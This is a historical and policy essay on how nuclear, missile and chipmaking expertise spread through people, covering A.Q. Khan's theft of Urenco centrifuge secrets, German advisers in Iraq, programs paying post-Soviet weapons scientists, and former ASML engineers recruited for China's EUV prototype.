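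Secrecy still protected the later designs. Zippe's report described an early machine, and European engineers improved on it a great deal over the next decade without publishing how, so anyone who wanted the better machines needed an insider.

### Urenco and its subcontractors

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their industrial partners founded Urenco in 1971 to sell enriched uranium, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Urenco drew its secrets from three national programs and relied on many outside firms for research and components, so it had to trust those firms' staff as well as its own.

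Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Dutch economics minister, defended the precautions of that period in a 2006 debate in the lower house of parliament. He said that until the early 1970s nobody had regarded centrifuges as a proliferation threat. But American officials had tried to make the technology secret in 1960, and in 1966 they commissioned a classified study of how easily another country could build centrifuges. The Dutch may not have shared the American concern.

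### Khan at FDO

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had spent most of his adult life in Europe. He studied in West Berlin and Delft and earned a doctorate at Leuven in Belgium in 1972. According to WISE, an antinuclear information service, he then joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner.

Khan had clearance up to "secret." Foreigners from outside the three Urenco countries also needed approval from a joint commission of the three governments before working on the project, but a Dutch security officer never told the commission about him. British government papers summarized in Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021) show that he still spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at Almelo. He also spent several days in a part of the site known as the "brain box," where someone saw him carrying a writing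 pad. FDO let him take documents home to translate, and his wife helped.

This took little cunning. FDO needed a translator, Khan knew German and Dutch, and having him work on the papers at home was convenient for everyone.

Better vetting when Khan was hired in 1972 might not have stopped him, because he may not have planned to spy until he already had access to centrifuge technology. India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and that year Khan is said to have written twice to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services (Slijper, 2007, *Project Butter Factory*). Khan had hated India since boyhood, but when he was hired, Pakistan had no centrifuge program that a background check could have linked him to.

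### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, noticed what Khan was doing. In mid-1975 Khan asked Veerman to come to his home and photograph centrifuge drawings. The Dutch interior ministry's inquiry, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), accepts that Veerman phoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. Nothing seemed to happen, so he called again. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

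Veerman next raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey in 1976. He spoke only generally because the supervisor was on good terms with Khan. He did not describe his suspicions in detail until September 1976, when he spoke to company directors and an officer of the Dutch security service, the BVD. Khan had left about nine months earlier.

Khan's behavior at a nuclear trade fair in Basel in October 1975 also made other people suspicious, and a security official at the economics ministry had him moved off centrifuge work. A limited inquiry found no reason to go further. Around the end of the year Khan went to Pakistan on vacation and did not return. He had already seen the most valuable material before he was reassigned, and he may have taken the reassignment as a sign that he was running out of time.

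FDO treated Veerman worse than it had treated Khan. In 1977 Veerman showed its management a letter in which Khan, now in Pakistan, asked him to photograph secret items. According to a 1979 BVD record, Veerman said he was told it would be better to burn the letter than to let the police get it. FDO applied for permission to dismiss him in October 1977, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that his warnings had probably led to his dismissal.

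Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, doubts that Khan would have failed if FDO had listened to Veerman, though he thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have stopped Khan. The timing supports his doubt, since Khan had done his translating before Veerman's first call and would have kept what he learned from it. But an early investigation might have kept Khan from leaving with papers, and it would have warned Urenco's suppliers before he started placing orders.

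Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different explanation in 2005. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports his claim that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. In the 2006 debate the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, said that the government's files contained no sign of this. The criminal file on Khan had disappeared, probably in a routine clear-out, although Donner thought it was the least likely place to find traces of a foreign service. Lubbers's claim could still be true. If it is, the Netherlands let Khan go deliberately in 1975, and American officials misjudged what he could do once he was home.

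The Netherlands prosecuted Khan only after Pakistan's enrichment project became public in 1979. A court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Officials saw little point in trying him again, since Pakistan would not hand him over.

A government working group concluded that the security rules would have been adequate if people had followed them. *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2004), a letter from the Dutch foreign minister, lists what changed afterward. Urenco improved its access controls and let fewer people see the whole technology. The security service now vets everyone in a sensitive post, and the company interviews staff when they arrive and, at length, when they leave.

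### What Khan took

The Dutch government has never settled what Khan took out of the country. Its public report of 1980 gave very little detail, as Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* points out. Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints but had taken knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and contacts with them.

The part about blueprints is hard to believe. Khan had drawings at home in 1975 and asked Veerman to photograph them. Pakistan's first two types of centrifuge closely followed Urenco designs, and Slijper notes that one was based on the German machine whose papers Khan had translated. When Brinkhorst gave his answer, another member of parliament objected that international inspectors had found drawings in Iran that apparently matched the Dutch ones. Some drawings could have come from other people, though. Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's who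 worked for another Urenco subcontractor, once had a suitcase of drawings of centrifuge parts, according to his former boss.

Brinkhorst was right about the suppliers. A centrifuge contains parts that few companies could make in the 1970s, and Khan knew which ones. The best evidence of how valuable this knowledge was comes from Brinkhorst himself, who explained that the government had kept the full report on Khan secret for so long because its details of suppliers and components amounted to a shopping list.

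Khan also had three years of experience in a working centrifuge laboratory. He had not designed the machines, and much of his research concerned metals and welding. But he had seen what a successful program looked like, and he knew whom to ask when something went wrong. He wrote to Veerman for help, and FDO sent parts to Pakistan at his request.

### Pakistan's own engineers

When Khan came home, Pakistan already had people who could use what he brought. More than a hundred Pakistani scientists had trained in the United States under Atoms for Peace, an American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. One of them became chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, which began an enrichment project before Khan returned. Khan soon took over enrichment and built a plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The commission was responsible for the weapon itself, although Khan is often called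 the father of the Pakistani bomb.

The plant took years to get working. Pakistan did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb until about the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after Khan's return, even though it had proven designs, a list of suppliers and strong political support. Engineers had to learn to assemble the machines, keep them from breaking and run large numbers of them together. The designs were meant for European factories, so Pakistan had to buy many parts abroad, and foreign governments gradually made this harder.

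Slebos was one of the main suppliers. He had studied metallurgy with Khan at Delft, and his employer dismissed him in 1976 after Urenco complained that he kept turning up in places where he had no reason to be. In early 1977, Khan asked him to supply the project. Slebos later said he had delivered everything from electronics to construction materials, much of it legal to export. *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy in The Hague, 1980) records that another Dutch firm sold Pakistan 6,500 specially hard tubes. Dutch investigators looked at companies that had supplied Urenco and prosecuted only one firm and one person.

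Khan's theft was probably more useful to Pakistan than Fuchs's was to the Soviet Union, because it helped with producing fissile material, the slowest step in both programs, rather than with the design of the bomb. Pakistan had also hoped to make plutonium with a French plant, but France pulled out in 1978 under American pressure. Nobody knows how long the centrifuge program would have taken without Khan, but any time he saved on enrichment probably gave Pakistan the bomb sooner.

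### The sales network

Khan also used Pakistan's purchasing system to sell to other countries, drawing on the designs, experienced staff and circle of foreign businessmen he already had. *The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) describes him as the starting point of a global network. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan also offered help to Iraq.

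In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying five containers of enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya publicly gave up its nuclear program two months later. Khan confessed on television in early 2004 and took sole responsibility. President Musharraf pardoned him but confined him to his home. Slijper suspects that a trial would have embarrassed Pakistani officials, who had either failed to notice the sales or quietly allowed them.

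Slebos's punishment was lighter still. In the 1980s a Dutch court let him off with a fine for illegally exporting equipment to Pakistan. In 2005 another court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, for later exports. By then he had openly admitted helping Pakistan's program for almost three decades. Prosecutors could charge him with breaking export rules, but Dutch law had no offense of helping another country build a bomb.

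The network shows that one breach of security can do harm for decades. Officials stopped the ship almost 28 years after Khan left FDO. The Dutch had tightened security at Urenco long before then, but the stolen designs were still good enough to sell.

### Iraq's hired specialists

Iraq began looking seriously for ways to enrich uranium after Israel bombed its French-built reactor in 1981. It tried other methods first and assigned the centrifuge work to Obeidi's team in 1987. The team had Zippe's published report, plenty of money and educated engineers, but nobody who had built a modern centrifuge.

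Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab had all worked at MAN Technologie, a West German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. From 1988 they advised Mahdi Obeidi's centrifuge engineers in Iraq, and the Iraqis obtained classified drawings and some components. The team ran a prototype successfully in 1990, about three years after starting. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

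Unlike Khan, the Germans had no stake in Iraq. They sold their expertise on short visits to a team that knew which problems it wanted solved. This worked because the Iraqis could continue the work on their own between visits. The Germans had also worked on newer machines than Khan had, so Iraq skipped some of the steps Pakistan had gone through.

But Iraq had only a prototype, and a bomb would have needed a plant with many reliable machines. Iraq planned to make them with equipment and materials it was still buying abroad when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The sanctions that followed cut off the supplies, the Gulf War damaged the facilities, and inspectors then dismantled the program. Obeidi buried some of the drawings in his garden and handed them to the Americans in 2003.

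Nobody can be sure how close Iraq was. The New York Review of Books says Iraq had the money and the scientists it needed, but inspectors found a shortage of skilled people. Both could be true, because a few good physicists and engineers can develop a prototype, but a plant also needs many experienced technicians and managers.

### Why Libya achieved so little

Libya also hired a foreign centrifuge specialist, and did so before Iraq. Libya later told international inspectors that it began working with him in the 1980s but still had no working centrifuge when he finished in 1992. From the late 1990s it bought from Khan's network instead, ordering thousands of machines and receiving documents on a weapon design. Much of the equipment was still in its packing crates when Libya gave up the program.

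| | Pakistan | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of expertise | A returning national with three years' experience | German specialists on short visits | A hired foreign specialist, then Khan's network |
| People at home | Trained scientists and a growing engineering staff | Capable engineers, too few technicians | Very few of either |
| What it had to show | Highly enriched uranium and a bomb | A working prototype by 1990 | A few test machines and unopened crates |

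Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that rulers who dominate decisions at the expense of formal state institutions, as those of Iraq and Libya did, are more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons and less likely to get them. Her book *Unclear Physics* (2016) draws on archives and on interviews with scientists and officials from both countries. According to the Wilson Center's summary, also titled *Unclear Physics*, she argues that state capacity largely determined how far each program got.

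A shortage of money or outside help cannot explain the difference. Asmussen notes in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a review of the book, that both programs were well funded and had international assistance. Some of it came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear energy as well as inspecting for weapons.

Saddam Hussein's Iraq had large ministries and universities. The regime supervised its scientists badly, however, and for years did not know how little they had achieved. Muammar Gaddafi had deliberately broken up much of the Libyan state in the name of popular rule. A centrifuge program needs somebody to set a budget, recruit staff, keep them for ten years and notice when the work is going badly. Gaddafi had the money to buy centrifuges, but he had weakened the institutions that could have managed such a program.

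The leaders of Iraq and Libya may also not have wanted the bomb badly enough. The New York Review of Books suggests that both were ambivalent about it and always put the survival of the regime first. This fits Libya fairly well, since Gaddafi traded the program away for better relations with the West. It fits Iraq less well after 1987, when the regime set deadlines and spent freely. Libya's last attempt also failed partly because the ship was intercepted before Libya could try to use the equipment in the crates.

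### Kemp's argument against technology controls

Scott Kemp, a physicist at MIT and former science adviser at the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could reach. He thinks the Khan story has misled people. Because Pakistan and its customers got centrifuges through theft and smuggling, governments concluded that they could prevent proliferation by stopping both.

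Kemp's evidence is the history of the other programs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he describes studying 21 centrifuge programs and interviewing technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that 14 countries had succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources," as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 13 of 20 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but the difference hardly matters. Formerly secret American and British studies also support Kemp's view that the basic machine is easy to build.

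Australia's program, for example, began with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. The machines and tools such a team needs were advanced in the 1950s but have since become ordinary. Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s.

In the program histories, countries that had gained tacit knowledge from working on an older kind of centrifuge developed the Soviet kind hardly any faster, on average, than countries that started with it. There are too few cases to rule out a saving of about a year, but they suggest that knowing which design works can be worth more than years of practice with one that doesn't. If so, Zippe did more to spread centrifuges by writing his report than he could have by training people one at a time.

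Kemp does not think every state can succeed, because a government still has to know how to run a research program. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions, so he and Braut-Hegghammer agree on a good deal. Kemp advises addressing the reasons states want the bomb, such as security threats and prestige. Most countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped without building a bomb.

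### How far the argument holds

Kemp's examples include several rich countries with strong industries that could work without much secrecy. In Australia, a handful of engineers could order parts and ask colleagues for advice. A poorer state with a secret weapons program has a harder job. It also has to go from a few machines in a laboratory to a plant that runs for years. Iraq was at this stage when the war came. The success of small teams is good evidence that getting a few machines to work is easy, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to build and run a plant.

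The states that most wanted bombs went to great trouble to get foreign help. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea would have had little reason to pay smugglers and risk exposure if they could easily have done the work alone. Kemp might answer that officials under pressure prefer to buy a proven machine even when their own engineers could develop a simpler one. This is plausible, particularly for Libya, where nobody could run a development program. Even so, export controls would still hinder the governments that cannot manage without imports, and Kemp accepts that technology barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse.

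His conclusion also may not apply to other ways of enriching uranium. Acton writes in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that an American company gave up on laser enrichment in 1999, after a 27-year national effort that cost more than $2 billion. Centrifuges spread because Steenbeck's team found a fairly simple design and Zippe described it publicly. Without those two steps, controls on equipment and people might have worked for much longer.

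Delay had some value in these cases, even if Kemp is right that controls could not have prevented the spread of centrifuges forever. If Iraq had finished a plant before 1990, it would have faced the coalition in Kuwait with a bomb or close to one. The controls of the time did little to prevent that, since German firms and former employees faced few obstacles in supplying Iraq. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered the program, the main supplier countries extended their controls to many goods with both civilian and nuclear uses.

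Buying abroad also makes a program easier to detect. Libya's program depended on ships, bank transfers and foreign workshops, and intelligence agencies had penetrated Khan's network well before they stopped the BBC China. Controls that push a state toward smugglers can therefore help expose its program. But a state that gives up on imports altogether becomes harder to watch, and Kemp warns that a centrifuge program built from local parts would be extremely hard to detect.

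Brinkhorst told the Dutch parliament that countries seeking weapons now hardly tried to buy the best equipment from the West and instead looked for less advanced goods not on the control lists. He presented this as a success for export controls, but countries might also do this if Kemp is right that the less advanced goods are enough. Dutch officials can refuse to license unlisted goods when they suspect the buyer, but Brinkhorst admitted that knowledge in people's heads is much harder to control. When another member proposed keeping students from distrusted countries out of nuclear courses, he replied that the Netherlands needed skilled workers from abroad, including from India, which had the bomb and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

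## Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that thousands of its weapons specialists would sell their skills abroad, as a few German centrifuge experts had just done in Iraq. The Soviet state had run several hundred institutes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Estimates of the number of senior scientists at these institutes ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit by GAO, which investigates government spending for the US Congress.

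Many of the nuclear specialists lived in ten closed cities that did not appear on public maps until 1992. About 760,000 people lived in these cities, and 122,000 of them worked for the main nuclear enterprises. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) recounts that Vladimir Nechai, the director of a leading nuclear weapons laboratory, killed himself in October 1996, partly out of shame. His staff had not been paid for five months, and their wages, when paid, averaged about $30 a month.

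The fear seemed to be confirmed when Russian police stopped more than 60 missile specialists and relatives at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for North Korea. The specialists worked at the Makeyev design bureau, which designed submarine-launched missiles and whose budget had just been cut. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2000) dates the incident to October 1992, but IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, which carries a Washington Post report, dates it to the summer of 1993. The IOL article adds that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the scientists eventually reached North Korea.

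### Paying scientists to stay

In February 1992 the US secretary of state, James Baker, and President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center, which would pay weapons scientists in Moscow to do civilian research (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Later that year, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement to establish it. A sister organization, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, followed in 1993. The two centers began funding projects in 1994 and 1995.

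To get a grant, a team of scientists wrote a proposal, for example on cancer drugs or reactor safety. Their government had to approve it and certify the team's weapons experience before the center sent it to the donors. American officials checked whether the project conflicted with US policy, whether the science was sound and whether the results could help anybody build weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team. Of the 148 proposals reviewed before a meeting in March 2001, 92 met the American criteria, but the State Department funded only 31.

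The centers paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts and limited what the institutes could charge for overhead. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Most of the work was part-time. In 2000, nearly half of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked 50 days or fewer. But 50 days' pay was about $1,000, roughly what an average Russian worker earned in a year, so even a small grant could support a family.

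By the end of 2000, the centers had employed about 21,000 senior scientists with money from all donors, or between 28 and 70 percent of the total, depending on which estimate of the total is right. The Moscow center eventually supported about 74,000 people and spent more than $860 million on projects, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That is less than $12,000 per person over the whole period, including equipment.

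### Looking for civilian jobs

Grants could support scientists for a few years, but they did not give them new careers. Two US Department of Energy programs tried to do so. The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (started in 1994) eventually paired weapons institutes with American companies that might sell what the institutes developed. The Nuclear Cities Initiative (started in 1998) tried to bring employers into the closed cities, where Russian officials wanted 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs.

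The Nuclear Cities Initiative had created work for about 370 people by the end of 2000, most of it part-time, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). It had spent $15.9 million, about 70 percent of it in the United States, mainly on overhead and labor at national laboratories. About half of its projects, such as school exchanges and deliveries of medical equipment, were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. Similarly, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that only 37 percent of the older program's first $63.5 million had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union.

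Weiner estimates that the United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 to keep Soviet weapons expertise from spreading. She credits the programs with supporting scientists when they had little or no other income, but concludes that few of the efforts to create jobs succeeded. She mainly blames the American departments for defining the task and measuring success in ways that suited themselves. The laboratories' share of the money fits her explanation. But any program would have struggled to attract investors to remote cities that foreigners needed permission to enter, in a country whose economy was in crisis.

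### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out whether the grants kept scientists away from hostile states. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes their survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and 38 percent had never applied.

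The survey asked about willingness to move to countries such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea and work there in one's own field. This is a looser question than whether someone would build weapons for those countries, since a physicist could say yes while imagining a university post. Twenty-one percent were willing to consider it. Among scientists with Western grants the share was 12 percent, compared with 25 percent among the rest. (The two groups were the same size, so these shares average 18.5 percent rather than 21. The figures presumably come from slightly different sets of respondents.)

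Ball concluded that "the programs work," and Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, also judged them a success overall. The survey doesn't prove this, because the donors chose whom to fund. Scientists who won Western grants were probably better known abroad and had better prospects to begin with, so they had less reason to move to North Korea even without a grant. Failed applicants would have made a better comparison group, but the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied. Grant recipients were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants. This partly addresses the concern that recipients were abler scientists, but not the concern that they already had more Western contacts.

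The Moscow center also paid for the survey, so the program was funding its own evaluation. Scientists who hoped for another grant had a reason to give the reassuring answer. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the survey team out of its institutes, which employed many of the people Western governments worried about most. Within the sample, though, scientists who had done weapons research were no more willing to go than the others.

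### Who received the money

The most damaging audit was GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), which examined the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. The auditors found that 54 percent of the 6,453 people paid on 97 projects had never claimed weapons experience. One project had proposed a team of 27 but paid 152 people. The Energy Department said it had helped create 2,790 private-sector jobs, but it relied on companies and institutes to report the numbers honestly. One institute credited with 350 jobs told the auditors that it had employed only 160 people, mostly part-time.

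The 54 percent may be too high, because some people probably had experience they did not declare. The Russian and Ukrainian governments disliked the requirement to declare it, and some American laboratory officials said it was illegal in Russia even to ask. But 972 of the people on these projects were born in 1970 or later, so they were almost certainly too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Livermore officials defended paying younger scientists by saying that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. It does, but that is also a reason against paying them. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists, who could then learn weapons skills from older colleagues.

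GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* points out that the science centers' agreements let scientists continue other research for their institutes, including, in Russia, nuclear weapons research. China Daily's *Russia abandons $1B Western aid to weapons program* (2011) quotes Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, as saying that whatever good the Moscow center had done "it probably undid by supporting these institutes."

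This criticism is too harsh if the goal was to stop weapons knowledge from spreading, because a Russian scientist who spends part of the year on cancer drugs and the rest on Russian warheads is not helping Iran. But the United States also wanted Russia to shrink its weapons complex, and subsidizing the institutes worked against that goal.

### How Russia left

President Dmitry Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the Moscow center. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* explains that Russian officials had long complained about the center's tax-free status and worried that it exposed Russia to espionage. They also considered its work finished, because most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died and the government was spending more on science. That view had some merit, since the programs had been running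 for 16 years by then. The center closed its Moscow office in July 2015 and moved its staff to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation*.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative had already ended in 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired. The Ukrainian center outlasted both, but in January 2026 the United States put it on a list of 66 international organizations to leave (Federal Register, 2026). The State Department's reasons for the whole list included mismanagement and waste, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

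### Why so few scientists went

The exodus of weapons scientists that governments feared did not happen. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. Many of those who emigrated went west. About 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, although *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

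Ball and Gerber's result makes the small number of known cases more surprising. If a fifth of even 30,000 senior scientists would have considered working in a hostile state, there were about 6,000 potential recruits. The known cases are a tiny fraction of that, so something other than unwillingness must have kept most of those 6,000 at home.

Western money is part of the answer, but most grants paid only for part-time work, and many scientists got none. The grants were also less generous than the jobs West Germany had offered its rocket engineers to get them to leave Egypt. Patriotism probably mattered too. The scientists in the survey said that Russia's interests came before their own, and most favored controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. The state enforced such controls, as the airport case shows, and kept the closed cities under tight security.

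American officials hoped that scientists would be less likely to leave if their relatives could find work in the same city. But families could also leave together, and some of the missile specialists at the airport had brought theirs.

Weak demand may have been just as important, though it is harder to measure. Only a few governments wanted such weapons badly enough to hire foreigners to develop them, and some of those governments could not have made much use of the help, as Libya's experience with its centrifuges showed. Igor Domaradskij, who had directed a Soviet biological weapons institute, was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. He later made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic, and reportedly got no response.

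Counting emigrants also misses people who shared their knowledge without leaving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that the problem had shifted from emigration toward training foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds. Training abroad had earlier helped several states staff their bomb programs.

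### Danilenko and Iran

In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a detonation system suitable for a nuclear weapon. News reports identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian. Albright, Brannan and colleagues say in *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?* that he worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002.

Danilenko was an expert in using explosives to make tiny diamonds for industry. He told RFE/RL that he had never been a nuclear scientist and understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics." He did not deny doing secret work at a Soviet weapons laboratory or lecturing Iranians on explosives. According to Arab News, he reportedly told the agency's investigators that he thought he was only helping with civilian engineering.

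Inter Press Service argued that Danilenko had worked only on diamonds throughout his career. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns*, replies that Danilenko spent almost 30 years at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory and that published sources connect him to explosives research that was vital to Soviet bombs. Gorwitz is more convincing, but Danilenko's background doesn't show whether he knew what his students wanted the knowledge for.

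Robert Kelley, a former inspector for the agency, disputed a different part of the case. The agency had described a chamber for explosives tests at an Iranian military site, and unnamed diplomats implied that Danilenko had helped build it. Kelley said the chamber was "not important at all," according to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011). Even if he was right, his objection would not affect the evidence about the lectures.

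Danilenko would have been hard to stop, whatever he intended. His civilian specialty was real and used much of the same knowledge as weapons work, so he could travel and teach without appearing to sell secrets.

### The origin of North Korea's engines

North Korea already had a missile program when the Makeyev specialists tried to go there. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments* cites unnamed military sources in Tokyo who reported an unsuccessful test of the country's Nodong missile in June 1992. So any Russians who arrived would have had local engineers to work with.

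The best evidence that Makeyev technology reached North Korea is the Musudan missile, which flew successfully in June 2016. According to the Washington Post report, it appears to have the same engine and many of the same features as the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile that Makeyev designed. This resemblance doesn't show whether North Korea got the technology from advisers, drawings or smuggled hardware. If the advisers brought the design in the 1990s, North Korea needed about 20 years to make it fly, which suggests that manufacturing was a serious obstacle. North Korea may also have obtained engines or parts much later.

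Analysts also disagree about which country the technology came from. In 2017 the missile expert Michael Elleman argued that the engine in North Korea's newer long-range missiles came from a Soviet engine family produced in Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials denied supplying it. In *Did Ukrainian Scientists Arm North Korea's Nuclear Power?*, Shuster (2018) maintains that North Korea could not launch warheads without Russian or Ukrainian technology. If the engines were smuggled out of a factory, paying scientists to stay in their home countries would have done little to prevent the smuggling.

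## Former ASML engineers and China's chipmaking machines

In its attempt to copy a machine for making advanced computer chips, China appears to be using both recruited engineers and smuggled parts, as North Korea may have done with its missiles. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. But China has hired some of the people who helped develop them, so the case tests whether recruitment can defeat a control on hardware.

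### Why AI chips depend on lithography

Chip factories make circuits by lithography, which uses light to print a pattern onto a disk of silicon called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, so more computing power fits on each chip. The most advanced of the older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and focus it through a layer of water, so engineers call them immersion machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light at 13.5 nanometers, according to TrendForce (2025).

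Chipmakers name each generation of chips in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer chips. Immersion DUV machines can make 7-nanometer chips if the factory prints each difficult layer in several passes. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) explains that China cannot effectively go below 7 nanometers without EUV. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began 7-nanometer production in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometers.

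A replacement for EUV would also have to be fast enough for mass production. One Chinese machine draws very fine circuits with an electron beam, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that it is too slow because it works across the wafer point by point.

An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Most materials absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. Each machine weighs about 180 tons, costs around $250 million and has more than 100,000 components. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. It built its first working prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019.

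The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and a planned sale fell through the next year. Washington later restricted exports of many other chipmaking tools and of finished AI chips. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) responded to the suspicion by stressing how hard such a machine is to copy. A stolen machine would still be useful because engineers could measure parts that work, but they could not tell from a finished mirror how its makers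 had polished it.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The account rests mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said that former ASML engineers had built the prototype and that it could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It filled nearly an entire factory floor because the team had failed to make it as compact as ASML's machines and had enlarged it to increase its power.

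The team included recently retired engineers and scientists who were born in China and had worked for ASML. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. Government policy documents reviewed by Reuters offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, plus help with buying a home.

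The project also obtained parts for the recruits to work with. It salvaged some from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand, sometimes using chains of intermediaries to hide the buyer. It also used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took apart components from DUV and EUV machines and tried to reassemble them, with a camera filming each desk and a bonus for those who succeeded. If this is accurate, some EUV parts have reached China, whether or not a complete machine has.

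The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. They also said copying ASML's technology would have been nearly impossible without the company's veterans. Outsiders can't check that, but some of the recruitment is visible in public records. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, moved to a state optics institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

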